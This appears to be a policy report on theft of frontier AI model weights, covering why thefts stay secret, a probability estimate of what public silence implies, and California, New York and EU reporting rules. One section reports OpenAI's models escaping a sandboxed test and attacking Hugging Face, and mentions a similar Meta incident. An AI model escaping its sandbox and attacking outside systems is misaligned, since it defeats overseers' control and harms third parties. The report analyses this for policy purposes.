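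Hobbyists publish weights because they want other people to use the model or want credit for the leak. A state or a rival company gains more from using the model in secret. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, warns that a country that steals weights could wipe out years of a competitor's technological lead. Publishing the weights would share that advantage with everyone else and alert the developer, which could then close the route before the thief came back for the next model. A criminal might instead demand money for staying quiet, and a developer that paid would also want to keep the theft secret.

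Confirmation is difficult when nobody outside has the file. A criminal may invent a theft in order to sell a fake model, and an anonymous source may confuse access to a hosted model with possession of its weights. The developer or a government could settle the matter but may not want to. Even after OpenAI had publicly described its models' July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, the FBI declined to comment, according to Combs (2026), in *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*

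### The break-in at OpenAI's internal forum

In early 2023 a hacker got into an online forum where OpenAI's employees discussed the company's latest technology, and took details of its designs. The New York Times reported in July 2024 that the hacker had not reached the systems where OpenAI built and stored its models. OpenAI's executives told employees and the board about the breach in April 2023, but decided not to tell the public because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They also believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government, and did not inform the FBI.

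The news report came about 15 months after the staff meeting, and the public learned of the break-in only because people who knew about it spoke to a reporter. If a theft of weights took as long to emerge, the public record in December 2026 would be reasonably complete only up to about September 2025.

The case shows that a leading developer can keep a break-in from the public for more than a year without breaking any disclosure rule that is known to have applied. It does not show that OpenAI would hide the theft of a model's weights. That would be far more serious than the theft of messages, more people would probably have to know about it, and OpenAI has since promised to report such breaches to European regulators.

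Microsoft was much quicker than OpenAI to disclose a breach. It detected the infiltration of its email systems that Bengio and colleagues cite on 12 January 2024 and announced it a week later, though the intruders had been inside since late November. US securities rules may be one reason for the difference, because OpenAI was not a listed company in 2023. Since December 2023, the rules have required listed companies to disclose a cyberattack within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to investors.

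### How much silence lowers the odds of a theft

Let *p* be the chance that a thief has taken a leading developer's weights, estimated before considering the public silence. Let *q* be the chance that such a theft would have become public by now. Then

*P*(theft, given silence) = *p* × (1 − *q*) / [*p* × (1 − *q*) + (1 − *p*)]

If we start with a 20% chance of a theft, 20 of 100 possible histories include one. If thefts become public 10% of the time, two of those 20 thefts are publicly known and 18 are still secret. The other 80 histories also have no publicly known theft, because none occurred. A theft has therefore occurred in 18 of the 98 histories with no publicly known theft, or about 18%. If thefts become public 90% of the time, only two of the 20 stay secret, and the figure is two in 82, or about 2%.

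| Estimate before considering the silence | If 10% of thefts become public | If 50% do | If 90% do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 18% | 11% | 2% |
| 50% | 47% | 33% | 9% |

The evidence suggests that a theft of model weights by hobbyists would have about a 90% chance of becoming public, and a theft by a state a much lower one. The absence of public reports is therefore good evidence that no hobbyist has stolen a leading closed model, because copies would probably be all over the internet. It is much weaker evidence that no state has. Anthropic admits that it can't yet protect its weights against the most sophisticated states, and an intruder skilled enough to get in may also be skilled enough to avoid detection.

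A theft by a state could still become public. Large companies find it hard to keep secrets from reporters, as the forum case shows, and the US government has been willing to accuse Chinese companies of distillation by name. A thief who offered a stolen model as a service would also risk someone recognising its answers. If these possibilities raise the chance of exposure to 30%, the lack of a public report lowers the estimate from 20% to about 15%. That is still a small change, and the 20% is invented. A better starting estimate would have to come from evidence about attackers and defences.

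The lack of public reports is stronger evidence against frequent theft than against rare theft. If thieves had taken leading developers' weights 20 times, and each theft independently had a 10% chance of becoming public, the chance that all 20 were still secret would be only 12%.

### What developers have to report

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state. Accessing, modifying or exfiltrating weights without authorisation counts as such an incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). New York's RAISE Act has the same condition.

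The injury condition excludes nearly every theft at the time a report would be most useful. When a developer discovers that someone has copied its model, usually nobody has been hurt yet. If someone later uses the copy in an attack, the developer would have to link the attack to the stolen model, which is hard when the model runs on the thief's own computers.

SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights from outsiders and their own staff, as *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* explains. The public can read these plans but may never learn that one has failed.

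The EU's Code of Practice goes further, because unauthorised access to weights can be a reportable breach even if nobody is injured. The code binds only the companies that sign it, and they report to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises general-purpose models. Bengio and colleagues name eight signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral, but not Meta.

| Rules | Is a theft that injures nobody reportable? | Who receives reports of covered incidents | What the public learns |
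| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53 | No | The Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days | Anonymised annual summaries from 2027 |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | No | A state office, within 72 hours | Annual reports from that office |
| EU Code of Practice | Yes, if the breach is serious | The AI Office, with an initial report within five days | No duty to publish the incident report |

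California shortens its reporting deadline to 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. It also lets members of the public report incidents, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, but outsiders will seldom know about a secret theft. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the state has no systematic way to check whether companies comply and has to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. A theft might have become public through much the same sources without the law.

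### Why California's law did not cover OpenAI's July incident

The attack on Hugging Face was the first prominent test of SB 53. OpenAI's models had escaped from a test to carry it out, but OpenAI did not have to report it. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says this was both because there were no deaths, injuries or catastrophe and because the law excludes the kind of safety test OpenAI was running. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California officials agreed the incident fell below the reporting threshold.

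State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, told KQED in July that he still considered it strong but unfinished. By September he was arguing that Governor Gavin Newsom should have signed his earlier, broader bill. Newsom had vetoed that bill because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which he thought could give the public a false sense of security.

OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California in August to extend it to models in training or testing. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that developers would have to monitor these models for behaviour that could get past another company's security and expose its confidential information. This would address the July incident but not ordinary weight theft. If a spy copied OpenAI's own model and nobody was hurt, OpenAI would still not have to report the theft under the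 part of the law that covers weights.

The July incident was also easier to discover than a secret theft would be. Hugging Face noticed the attack and announced it before it knew who was responsible. James (2026) reports that OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face that its models were behind the attack. When a developer loses its own weights, there may be no outside victim to report the theft.

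KQED warned that silence from other developers, including Meta, did not mean their models had never escaped. Within days, Meta disclosed a similar incident. This concerned escaped models, not stolen weights, but it shows that a company's silence can be weak evidence that nothing happened when the company has no duty to report.

### What the known leaks can support

One well-documented case is enough to prove that weights can leak by a particular route. The known leaks show that an outside intruder can steal a small company's models, that a customer's employee can pass on a copy, and that weights can spread beyond approved researchers even when access requires an application. They don't show which route is most common, because leaks that stayed secret aren't in the public record.

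The leaks also show that within days, copies of a popular model can spread too widely to be recalled, as LLaMA's did. The known cases probably overstate the typical speed, because an obscure model might leak and spread so slowly that nobody writes about it.

Nobody can calculate from these cases how often thieves take weights, because nobody knows how many thefts stayed secret or how many copies thieves could have taken. The six leaks occurred within 23 months, between August 2022 and July 2024, and far fewer have come to light since. That decline is hard to interpret, because developers may have become more careful, they may be sending out fewer copies before release, or thieves may be drawing less attention.

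The leaks say little about how secure the leading developers are today. Assessments such as the December 2026 reviews are more direct evidence.

### The case for more disclosure and the case against it

Other companies can protect themselves sooner if they know how a thief got in. Leading developers use some of the same cloud companies, contractors and software, so a flaw that exposes one developer's weights may expose another's. Late notice delayed Notion's response to the Fireworks incident. Notion first heard about it on 2 November, almost four weeks after Fireworks discovered it, and only then disconnected its systems and deleted its data from Fireworks. Four days later, Notion learned that intruders might have accessed its customers' data.

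Governments also need to know whether a hostile state has a leading model. If it does, they can warn hospitals and power companies to expect more capable attacks, and give defenders wider access to the same model. Reports would also give legislators better evidence. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) argues that California must ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents, since one purpose of SB 53 is to produce evidence for later policy. Requiring every developer to report would also be fairer to honest companies, which now get bad publicity that silent competitors avoid.

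The security case against disclosing a theft is strongest when the details become public quickly. The thief can learn from an announcement what the developer has noticed, and therefore what it has missed. The announcement may also reveal a flaw that other companies have not yet fixed, or how an intelligence agency discovered the theft. Criminals and other states also learn that a stolen copy exists, and could try to buy or steal it.

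Early reports are also often wrong. According to 杨, Fireworks wrote in its notice of 9 October that it had found no sign that model data had leaked. The company corrected this a month later. Short deadlines can lead to false reassurance or false alarms. Reporting duties can also discourage companies from looking for incidents, because the duty usually begins when a company discovers one. A developer with excellent monitoring would report more thefts than a careless one and might appear less secure.

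Most of these objections apply to publication, not to confidential reports. There is a good case for requiring developers to tell a government quickly about any theft of a leading model's weights, whether or not anyone has been hurt, and for publishing the details after the investigation. Confidential reporting also carries a risk, because a government file on AI companies' security failures would be an obvious target for spies. Publishing anonymised totals would help the public only a little. There are so few leading developers that even a total of one could prompt people to try to identify the victim, so officials might have to delay publishing the total or leave out almost all the useful detail.

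*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes independent auditors with access to confidential records. The auditors would examine risks including model theft. They would give full reports to the company's board and sometimes to regulators, and publish a version without the sensitive details. This would be considerably better than relying on a company's own statements, but it would not soon settle whether a company had hidden a theft. The paper defines four levels of assurance, and auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest. According to the paper, the top two levels are not yet feasible. Even an honest company can't tell an auditor about a theft it never detected, though the auditor can check whether it keeps the logs needed to detect one.
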